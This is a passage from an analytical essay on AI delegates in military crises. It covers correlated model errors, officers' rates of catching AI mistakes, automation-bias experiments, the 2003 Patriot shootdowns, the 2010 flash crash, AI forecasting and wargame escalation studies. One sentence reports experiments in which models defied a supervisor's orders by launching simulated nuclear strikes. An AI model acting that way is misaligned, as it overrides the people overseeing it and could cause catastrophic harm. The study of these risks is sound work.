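Next, Orland needs a large set of ambiguous events whose true explanations are known, and two briefings for each, one written from each side of the river. Its own delegate reads Orland's briefings and the stand-ins read Tesk's. Suppose that none of 1,000 events was really an attack. Orland's delegate wrongly sees one in 50 of them, a stand-in does so in 60, and both do so in 24. Unrelated errors would overlap in about three events. When the two error rates differ, the correlation is

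(0.024 − 0.05 × 0.06) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.41

Even with 1,000 events, this estimate is rough. Chance could easily change the number of shared errors by ten in either direction, which would put the correlation between about 0.2 and 0.6.

People should decide which readings are wrong, using records that neither model has seen. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Such a judge would miss the errors Orland is trying to count.

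Jo and colleagues recommend testing a varied set of models and checking whether the conclusion holds under different baselines, which is useful here too. To estimate the risk of war, Orland should use the raw number of shared errors. To learn whether a different model would help, it should compare errors on events of similar difficulty, as judged by officers rather than models. If the overlap disappears within each level of difficulty, changing models probably won't help much.

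The stand-ins will mislead Orland in some ways. Tesk may have trained its delegate on secret files, and Tesk's officers may overrule it. The two countries also have different sensors, so their delegates will see different evidence of the same event. That should make their errors less alike than in a test where both briefings rest on one set of facts, though shared commercial satellite pictures and news reports would make them more alike. Since Orland can't know which stand-in is closest to Tesk's delegate, it should plan for the range of results and not just the average, and repeat the test when either side is likely to have changed models.

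The two governments could also cooperate by having a neutral body send both delegates the same invented crises and publish only how often both were wrong. Neither side would have to reveal its model or its individual answers to the other. But either could cheat by submitting answers from a different system, and both would have to trust the neutral body not to leak which crises their delegates misjudged.

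If the correlation is high, Orland could switch to a less similar model, though that model may be less accurate. Suppose both delegates err 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.77, and Orland's alternative errs 8% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.2 with Tesk's. Switching would cut the share of events that both misread from 3.9% to 1.6%, but raise the share that at least one misreads from 6.1% to 11.4%. Orland should switch only if it has good reason to believe that Tesk, when it sees an event correctly, will usually have the time and patience to let Orland's mistake pass.

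## Whether people catch the delegate's errors in time

A delegate's error leads to a harmful move only if nobody notices it before someone acts. The catch rate is the share of errors that people notice and stop in time, and it can matter as much as the delegate's accuracy:

errors acted on = errors made × (1 − catch rate)

A more accurate delegate can do more harm if its officers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one delegate makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 recommendations and its officers catch 80% of them, so four get through. Another makes only 10, but its officers catch 40%, so six get through. Accurate automation does seem to make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people wrongly relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate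 than when its accuracy varied.

### What makes an error easy to catch

Whoever checks the delegate's recommendation has to finish while there is still time to stop the action. An officer has all night to find out that Tesk's trucks are carrying bridge sections if Orland's delegate recommends moving the guns tomorrow, but she may have only a minute if it recommends shooting down an incoming missile.

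The officer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the delegate. A sentry at the river can look at the trucks, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov could compare the computer's warning with satellite images and ground radar. An officer who has only the delegate's summary can check whether it makes sense, but that won't expose a summary that is coherent and false.

Finally, language models' errors are often much less obvious than a map that puts Tesk's tanks in the middle of the sea, which nobody would act on. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Readers also lose some of their usual clues. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani says that AI "washes away signals about who the author is". A colonel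 who knows that one analyst always expects the worst can allow for it, but only if she can tell who wrote the report. In 2026, American officers called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after discovering how the analyst had produced the report.

### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten planes, with some of the plane's features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an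 AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People switched 23% of the time, and more often when the plane was harder to identify. How much they relied on the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. So an officer who has taken one short course on AI could be easier to mislead than one who has taken none.

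These figures count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, not how often the advice misled people. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice planes right, barely better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier planes, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets cared little whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but they switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly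 tested. This is encouraging because a well-tested adviser deserves more trust.

The paper cites West Point's training as a likely reason but can't prove it, because cadets might differ from other students before they arrive and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

In an Australian study, labels like those from image recognition software made no significant difference to whether officer cadets chose to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, some with labels and some without. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a study of 81 people could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets could also see for themselves whether the stranger was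 holding a rifle or a camera, whereas a minister reading a forecast of Tesk's intentions has no such direct evidence to check it against.

*Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract, and Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detail closed the gap. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

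An officer who trusts a machine less than a colleague may still miss most of its mistakes. For example, the officer might approve 70% of the machine's bad recommendations and 80% of the colleague's. More detail could also make a false recommendation more persuasive, unless the detail lets the officer check it.

None of these experiments used a language model, and there is less evidence on how well people catch language models' errors. Washington Technology reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. A trial with staff officers at the US Army War College exposed weaknesses in the models' calculation, geography and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine, but this doesn't show how often officers would miss those weaknesses under pressure. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko,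 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at two American war colleges. They said they would trust AI more in strategic decisions if its purpose wasn't lethal, people kept some control and there was international oversight. They may act differently in a real crisis. No published experiment seems to have counted how many of a language model's errors officers catch in a simulated crisis.

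### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and her colleagues count the *Vincennes* shootdown as an example, because the crew overrode a computer that was correct.

In their own experiment, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to count people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With only two possible answers and advice that is right or wrong at random, the adviser should disagree with the participant about half the time. But the percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, which is about as many as all the easy rounds with an algorithm as adviser. If such people were counted, the 8.3% for following wrong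 advice is probably too low, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm would count as having resisted it.

Even a modest amount of aversion can undo the benefit of checking. Suppose a delegate is wrong in 50 of 1,000 assessments. An officer catches 40 of those errors but also overrules 95 of the 950 correct assessments. That leaves 105 wrong assessments, more than twice as many as if she had stayed at home. If e is the delegate's error rate, c the catch rate and r the share of correct assessments she rejects, checking reduces the number of errors only if

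e × c > (1 − e) × r

With these numbers, r would have to be below about 4.2%.

This ignores that some errors are worse than others. If the delegate proposes shelling a riverbank, wrongly agreeing may start a war, whereas an officer who wrongly refuses may only lose an hour. A government could sensibly accept many unnecessary refusals of such proposals, but it should be less tolerant of an officer who dismisses correct warnings of an attack.

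Training that helps people catch errors may not make them less likely to reject correct output. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, who tested a short course for US intelligence analysts on spotting AI-generated images, note that earlier training had made people better at detecting fakes but no better at recognising real images.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies objects on its radar partly by how they fly. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, perhaps because the plane's equipment had failed.

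The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They couldn't see the plane, and their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't easily compare their screen with the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died. British investigators later found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, and that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

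The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot hit the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriot equipment tracked an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby, which kept the system from firing, until an officer ordered them to "ready" to keep the option of firing open. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and killed the pilot.

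Nothing stopped either fatal engagement, and the lessons of the first came too late to prevent the second. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, aided by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Those settings suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even rare classification errors were likely to kill someone.

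The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked all three things a checker needs. They had little time and no independent picture, and the error looked like a normal warning. A full delegate could put its supervisors in the same position. But most crises between states unfold over hours or days, and a government can consult embassies, foreign leaders by telephone, and several intelligence agencies. Other differences make a delegate more worrying. Patriot's task was much narrower, and engineers could inspect and tighten its classification rules, which they can't do so easily with a language model. The Patriot shootings also led to inquiries because the victims were allies, whereas a rival might have fired back.

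### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The crash of 2010 shows what can happen when machines react to one another. American share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. According to the US regulators' report, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

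High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, such a program sells 900. If traders pass the same contracts around five times as often, it sells 4,500, even with no new buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200.

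People saw prices collapse on their screens with no news to explain it. Many firms' systems paused automatically, and staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened. Some firms stopped trading altogether, which left even fewer buyers.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and began to recover. The prices of many individual shares swung wildly for several more minutes, and a few shares sold for a penny, but most were back near their earlier prices by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

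The five-second pause worked because it interrupted the programs and gave buyers a chance to return. It was far too short for anyone to understand what was happening. The exchange could impose the pause because every futures trader had to go through it.

Orland's and Tesk's delegates got into a similar loop in the solar storm example, but there is no exchange that can pause them both. If Orland's delegate paused on its own, Tesk could use the pause to attack, and nobody could undo the shelling afterwards the way an exchange can cancel trades. Crises also have no one quite like the bargain hunters who make money in markets by buying when prices fall too far. The nearest equivalent to a trading halt would be a pause that both governments agreed on in advance, with a telephone line for using it.

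There is also some doubt about how the crash began. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to it by spoofing, or placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but economists disagree about how much it contributed to the crash. If it contributed a lot, the crash happened partly because someone deceived the trading programs.

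### False confidence outside nuclear command

Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons mostly cover the launch decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that AI can shape that decision without being part of the launch system. The reports a president receives draw on ordinary sensors, conventional forces and intelligence offices, all of which increasingly use AI. An error there can pass up through several summaries to a leader who doesn't know that AI was involved and therefore trusts the report too much.

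Suppose a president thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is preparing a nuclear strike. Three agencies then report signs of preparation, and each report is five times as likely if the rival really is preparing. If the reports are independent, the odds are

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of about 56%. But if all three agencies relied on the same model's reading of the same photograph, the president has really received only one report. The odds are then 1/99 × 5, or about 5%. Everyone in the room may be calm, experienced and firmly in control of the weapons, and still be wrong by a factor of 11.

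Shanahan concedes that some of these effects may not differ much from those before AI. Leaders have always relied on analysts they never met, and agencies have often repeated one another's mistakes. He also doesn't point to a nuclear decision that AI has distorted. Still, the argument depends only on AI output getting into intelligence reports and readers sometimes being unable to tell. Both happened with the report on the Chinese ship, though it had nothing to do with nuclear launch.

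He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That is worth doing, but if nearly every report used AI somewhere, people would soon stop noticing the label. Showing which claims depend on a model and which reports share a source would help more. The president in the example could then see that the three warnings came from the same source.

### Speed against scrutiny

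Checking a delegate's advice uses up some of the time the delegate saves. Suppose a staff needs 60 minutes to assess a border incident and a delegate needs one. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the delegate saves only 14. If an officer approves the advice after 30 seconds, the delegate saves more than 58 minutes, but the officer has hardly enough time to read a summary and none to open the sources.

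A high volume of targets makes this worse. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If each target takes two hours to check, one day's output takes 100 hours, which is more than 12 officers can do in eight-hour shifts. One officer working alone would have less than ten minutes for each target.

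Armed forces are unlikely to hire all those checkers, since they adopt these systems partly to save staff. Kahn and her colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Some of the people no longer needed might have noticed a mistake. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgment risks becoming a procedure. People disagree about how far this has already happened. Early reports said that Israeli officers spent only seconds on targets from a system called Lavender, but Kahn and her colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

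Defenders of delegates can reply that only irreversible moves need a slow check. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) would make human verification mandatory for lethal actions. If ten of a delegate's 500 daily recommendations can't be undone, spending an hour checking each one takes only ten hours of work. Meanwhile, the delegate can redirect satellites and reposition patrols at full speed.

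This is a good rule, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Orland can put its guns back in their sheds, but it can't undo Tesk's decision to mobilise after seeing them. So a government should classify moves by how the rival might respond as well as by whether it can reverse them. The officer who checks the final, irreversible move may also be relying on hundreds of quick, unchecked judgements, and an hour may not be enough to find the false one. Above all, some irreversible moves are urgent, as the Patriot crews found. The rule works best for moves such as warning shells, where waiting an hour does little harm.

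### Measuring the catch rate

An assessor can measure the catch rate by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the officers stop. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag. The planted errors should include fabrications, misread sources, out-of-date records and deceptions by the rival. Real mistakes from the delegate's earlier tests are best, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

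The errors also have to be fairly rare. Kahn and her colleagues made their adviser's answers right or wrong at random, which is fine for a short experiment, but an adviser that was wrong half the time would soon make any officer suspicious. If one recommendation in 50 contains a planted error, 100 errors require 5,000 recommendations. If the officers catch 80 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. Fewer errors would give a less precise estimate.

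An error counts as caught only if the officer stops it before the action would have happened. The assessor should give different groups of officers 30 seconds, ten minutes or two hours to check, to measure how many more errors they catch with more time. Some officers should have the original sources and others only the delegate's report. If these two groups catch equally few errors, access to the sources isn't helping, perhaps because nobody has time to open them. The assessor must also count how often officers reject correct advice, because an officer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

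An assessor also needs a group without a delegate. VCU Wilder School describes two crisis simulations in which Christopher Whyte gave military and policy professionals no AI, an AI adviser, or an AI with the authority to decide. With the same three arrangements, an assessor could compare the AI errors that officers miss with the errors officers make on their own.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones went unnoticed:

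real errors made ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate for planted errors

If officers catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 12 real ones, the delegate probably made about 20 real errors, and the officers missed about eight. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. They may well be harder, since an assessor can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of. Officers may also be more alert in an exercise than in the third week of a real crisis. The true number of missed errors is therefore likely to be higher than eight.

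## Comparing the errors removed with the errors added

A government choosing between a delegate and its current officials needs to know which would let more harmful mistakes through. If every mistake did the same harm, the delegate would help only if

(human errors it keeps × share uncaught) + (new errors × share uncaught) < human errors × share uncaught

The right side describes officials working without the delegate. The left side has two terms because officers may notice familiar mistakes, such as reading hostility into a rival's repairs, and new ones, such as a cargo the delegate made up, at different rates.

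Here is an example with made-up figures. In 1,000 crises, officials working without an AI delegate make an error in 100, and their colleagues miss 20% of these errors. The delegate prevents 60 of the 100 errors but adds 20 of its own. Officials now miss 30% of the remaining human errors, because they trust the delegate more than they trusted one another. They miss half of the delegate's errors, which are fluently worded and hard to check.

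| | Errors in 1,000 crises | Share uncaught | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Delegate: human errors kept | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Delegate: new errors | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Delegate: total | 60 | 37% | 22 |

The delegate makes 40% fewer errors than people do, but the share of crises in which someone acts on an error rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The second figure matters more to anyone living near the border, even though a company could truthfully advertise the first.

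The delegate would match the officials if only eight new errors went uncaught, on top of the 12 human ones. If officers caught half of the new errors, it could make 16 in 1,000 crises, or 1.6 percentage points. It would also break even with 20 new errors if officers caught 60% of them instead of 50%. So a fairly small improvement in either the delegate or its officers would reverse the result.

### When some errors are worse than others

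The delegate in the example would do less harm than the officials if its average new error did less than 80% as much harm as a human error, since 12 + 10 × 0.8 = 20. If its new errors were twice as harmful as human ones, it would do 60% more harm than the officials.

The result also depends on which human errors the delegate removes. Suppose 60 of the officials' 100 errors are minor, with a harm of 1 each, and 40 are serious, with a harm of 10 each. Officials working alone then act on 12 minor errors and eight serious ones, for a total harm of 92. If the delegate removes all the minor errors but keeps the serious ones, officers miss 12 serious errors, for a harm of 120, so it does worse than officials alone even without new errors. If it instead keeps 40 minor errors and removes all the others, the harm from human errors falls to 12. The delegate then does better than officials alone as long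 as its ten uncaught new errors average less than eight units of harm each.

Real delegates might resemble either case. They might avoid some serious human errors, such as shooting down an airliner in a panic, but may well inherit others, such as misjudging what a rival wants.

The worst outcomes can also outweigh all the others combined. If one uncaught error in 1,000 started a nuclear war, and that war did 100,000 times as much harm as each of the other 999 errors, it would account for about 99% of all the harm. The government should then judge the delegate almost entirely by whether it makes that error more likely, which is very hard to test.

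### What nobody has measured

For real crises, every term in the formula is a guess. Nobody has counted how often officials err, how many of those errors a delegate would remove, or how many errors of either kind people would catch. Researchers have measured fabrication and inconsistency on test questions, but those results don't show how often either would occur in a crisis.

Two people who agree on the formula could still reasonably disagree about whether the delegate would make fewer uncaught errors than the officials. In the example, suppose officers miss 20% to 40% of the remaining human errors, the delegate adds 10 to 30 new errors, and 30% to 70% of those new errors go uncaught. The delegate's total is then between 11 and 37, compared with 20 for the officials.

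The formula also leaves out how often crises happen. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how leaders before the First World War thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This mistaken belief helped drive the rush to war. Many people now believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first. A delegate might cut the errors acted on from 2.0% to 1.7% of crises, yet make its government confident enough to enter 25% more crises. The total number of errors acted on would still rise, because 1.7 × 1.25 ≈ 2.1.

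### The case that delegates would reduce miscalculation

Few researchers claim outright that delegates would prevent wars. Some of the optimistic arguments come from people who think the warnings have gone too far. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) call it premature to restrict these models in national security. They point out that models can take in more data than people, process it faster and suggest options without human emotion.

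In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, sets out the arguments on both sides. He notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make mistakes that kill people, so relying on them less might improve performance. He also thinks pessimists often assume armed forces will behave foolishly. Commanders want their systems to work and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reason not to automate those weapons carelessly. This argument is plausible for nuclear weapons but less reassuring for ordinary decision support, where the Pentagon has made speed a priority.

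The best evidence for the optimists comes from forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting world events, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of data and computing power. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

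AI systems have also done well against stronger opponents. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means the teams are equal. The uncertainty ranged from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals still earned more points than any single bot.

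In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected forecasts from the superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

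Speed and thoroughness explain much of the bots' success. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A foreign ministry could therefore get a new forecast every hour of a crisis.

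### Why good forecasts don't guarantee good advice

Tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, but a delegate also has to predict what will happen if its own government makes a particular move. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems are still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but are only now building a benchmark to measure this.

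Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. In a hypothetical set of 200 border disputes, half involve weak rivals and half involve strong ones. Weak rivals withdraw 80% of the time and strong ones 10%, whether or not governments fire warning shells. Governments fire shells at 90 of the weak rivals and ten of the strong ones. Of the 100 rivals they shell, 73 withdraw. Of the 100 they don't shell, 17 withdraw. A delegate that learned from these cases could accurately predict that rivals usually withdraw after shelling, and then recommend shelling, even though shelling had no effect on whether they withdrew.

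The institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to find out whether AI systems can tell cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real crisis.

Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is usually good advice and helps win forecasting tournaments, but it may be dangerous in a crisis because an attack would break the status quo. Forecasts can miss rapid change. Top human forecasters and AI systems, for example, have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Historical averages are a poor guide in a field that is changing so quickly, and they may also be a poor guide in a crisis involving new weapons.

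Still, AI delegates should be compared with the officials who would otherwise do the job. Few of these officials are superforecasters, and most governments don't score their officials' predictions. An AI that matched the best human forecasters could be much more accurate than a foreign minister relying on intuition.

### The case that delegates would increase miscalculation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research organisation RAND, drew on a wargame with autonomous military systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A government that raises its systems' autonomy to impress a rival also gives its own officers less chance to stop a mistake. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals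 of de-escalation. The wargame predates current language models, so this prediction is probably more outdated than the finding about speed.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) takes a more moderate view. Its *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends limiting AI's part in decisions to preserve human judgement, and involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* proposes that military units record AI systems' faults and users' mistakes, which would help to fill in the missing terms of the formula.

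Fujimoto and Benz (2026) go further in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, arguing that no existing method can verify that an advanced model won't make decisions leading to catastrophic escalation. They contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned one of two missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no equivalent instrument exists for language models.

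This sets a standard that people don't meet either, since nobody can prove that a president won't start a war by mistake. But Fujimoto and Benz also make an argument about what happens after an accident. Governments normally clear up misunderstandings by explaining what went wrong until the other side is convinced. If a model fails for reasons its engineers can't explain, the government using it can't convincingly explain the failure or promise that it won't recur. The same accidental shelling could therefore be more dangerous if a delegate ordered it than if a nervous lieutenant did. In the formula, this would increase the harm done by new errors but not their number.

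They also cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which models defied a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. This is alarming, but it is an example of disobedience rather than miscalculation.

### The case for suspending judgement

Panda and Reddie doubt that games between models reveal anything about people, and they call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames. Strategists use wargames to study how people reason under pressure, and the discussion afterwards is often as valuable as the moves. Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

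A game between models can help estimate how many new errors a delegate makes, but it can't supply the formula's figures for human error, however many times researchers run it.

Horowitz agrees that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of AI's effect on nuclear stability. But he suggests the optimists and the pessimists could each be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Distrust can last too long, as it did during the American Civil War, when leading Union generals kept buying familiar muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had become reliable.

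The officers in the example could go through the same stages even if the delegate never changed. At first, they trust it too much and 22 errors get through. Then they lose faith in it and ignore it, so they are back to the 20 errors they made alone. Once they know its weaknesses, they might miss only 20% of the remaining human errors and 30% of the new ones, so that 14 get through.

Officers might never reach this last stage. Horowitz's model is general, and he notes that some technologies don't follow it. Officers need time to learn where a system fails, and they may have to keep starting over if their military replaces its AI models every few months.

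### Engineering the new errors away

Developers can reply that they can repair a model but nobody can repair human nature. In the example, they would need to prevent only four of the 20 new errors to break even. But people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when automation is more accurate. If officers missed 70% of the new errors instead of half, even cutting them from 20 to 12 would fall just short of breaking even.

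Elbaum and Panter tested how much two simple changes could reduce a model's aggression. They adapted an earlier wargame described in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). In that study, eight AI-controlled countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and all five models tested showed some escalation. The most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one that hadn't been further trained on human feedback.

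For their own version, Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate readily. Each game lasted 14 simulated days, and they ran ten games for each setting. They scored actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear ones. They tested two changes, lowering the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

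| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Added instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large effects for changes that cost nothing and require no technical skill. Violent escalation fell by over 80% with either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation instruction. Nuclear actions also fell to zero with that instruction, but they were already rare in the original setting, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games. If those six came from two games, there would be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing none in another ten games even if the instruction had no effect.

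None of the changes stopped escalation altogether. On the final day, the average score was 11.1 without any change, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

It is much less clear that the changes reduced miscalculation. No country in the neutral scenario had a true intention for the model to discover, so the researchers couldn't count false beliefs. If a model's most likely interpretation of a crisis is wrong, lowering the temperature will make it wrong more consistently. The de-escalation instruction indicates what kind of answer the user wants, and the model might follow it just as closely during a real invasion.

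The worse delegate can even get the better escalation score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 crises involve a real attack and that a delegate should recommend force only in those 50.

| Delegate | Force recommended | Wrongly recommended | Attacks missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Told to be calmer | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Better at recognising attacks | 55 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

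The calmer delegate recommends force least often, so it would probably get the lowest escalation score. But it makes four times as many errors as the delegate that is better at recognising attacks, and it misses three times as many attacks as the original. A rival that learned about its instructions could also exploit them, much as GPT-5.2's opponents exploited its restraint in Payne's open-ended games.

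Elbaum and Panter acknowledge much of this. They tested only one model, didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, and write that "not all escalation is undesirable". Their results still show that some of the aggression in earlier studies depended on settings a user can change. This should reassure people who thought models were inherently aggressive. But if 50 carefully chosen words can halve a model's aggression, a delegate in service may also become more aggressive because of a short, careless instruction.

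Developers will find some new errors easier to fix than others. Software can check that every claim in a report has a source, and a calculator can do the arithmetic. Blind spots that a rival goes looking for are harder to fix, as the repairs to the Go programs showed. The changes Elbaum and Panter tested wouldn't expose a forged document or restore a caveat that an earlier summary had dropped.

### How the answer depends on the use

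The same model could be worth using for one task and too dangerous for another, because a different part of the formula matters most in each.

| Use | What probably matters most |
|---|---|
| Summarising | Share of new errors uncaught |
| Warning | Number of new errors, especially false alarms |
| Forecasting | Number of human errors removed |
| Recommending | Human errors that remain because leaders reject good advice |
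| Acting | Share of all errors uncaught, and the harm they do |

People ask for summaries because they don't have time to read the originals, so they can't easily notice what a summary invents or omits. Even a low error rate could do damage if a headquarters produces thousands of summaries a week and other reports build on them. Staff can guard against this with fairly little effort, though, by comparing a sample of summaries with the originals and opening the source behind any claim that would justify using force.

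Attacks are so rare that most of a warning system's alarms could be false, as with the model that screened ships' papers. Horowitz points out that an AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones, which makes flaws more likely. But faster detection could give leaders more time to think. If they had ten minutes and the system cut the time needed to recognise a launch from three minutes to one, they would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. This could be valuable against hypersonic gliders, which could reduce decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, according to AI Frontiers' commentary.

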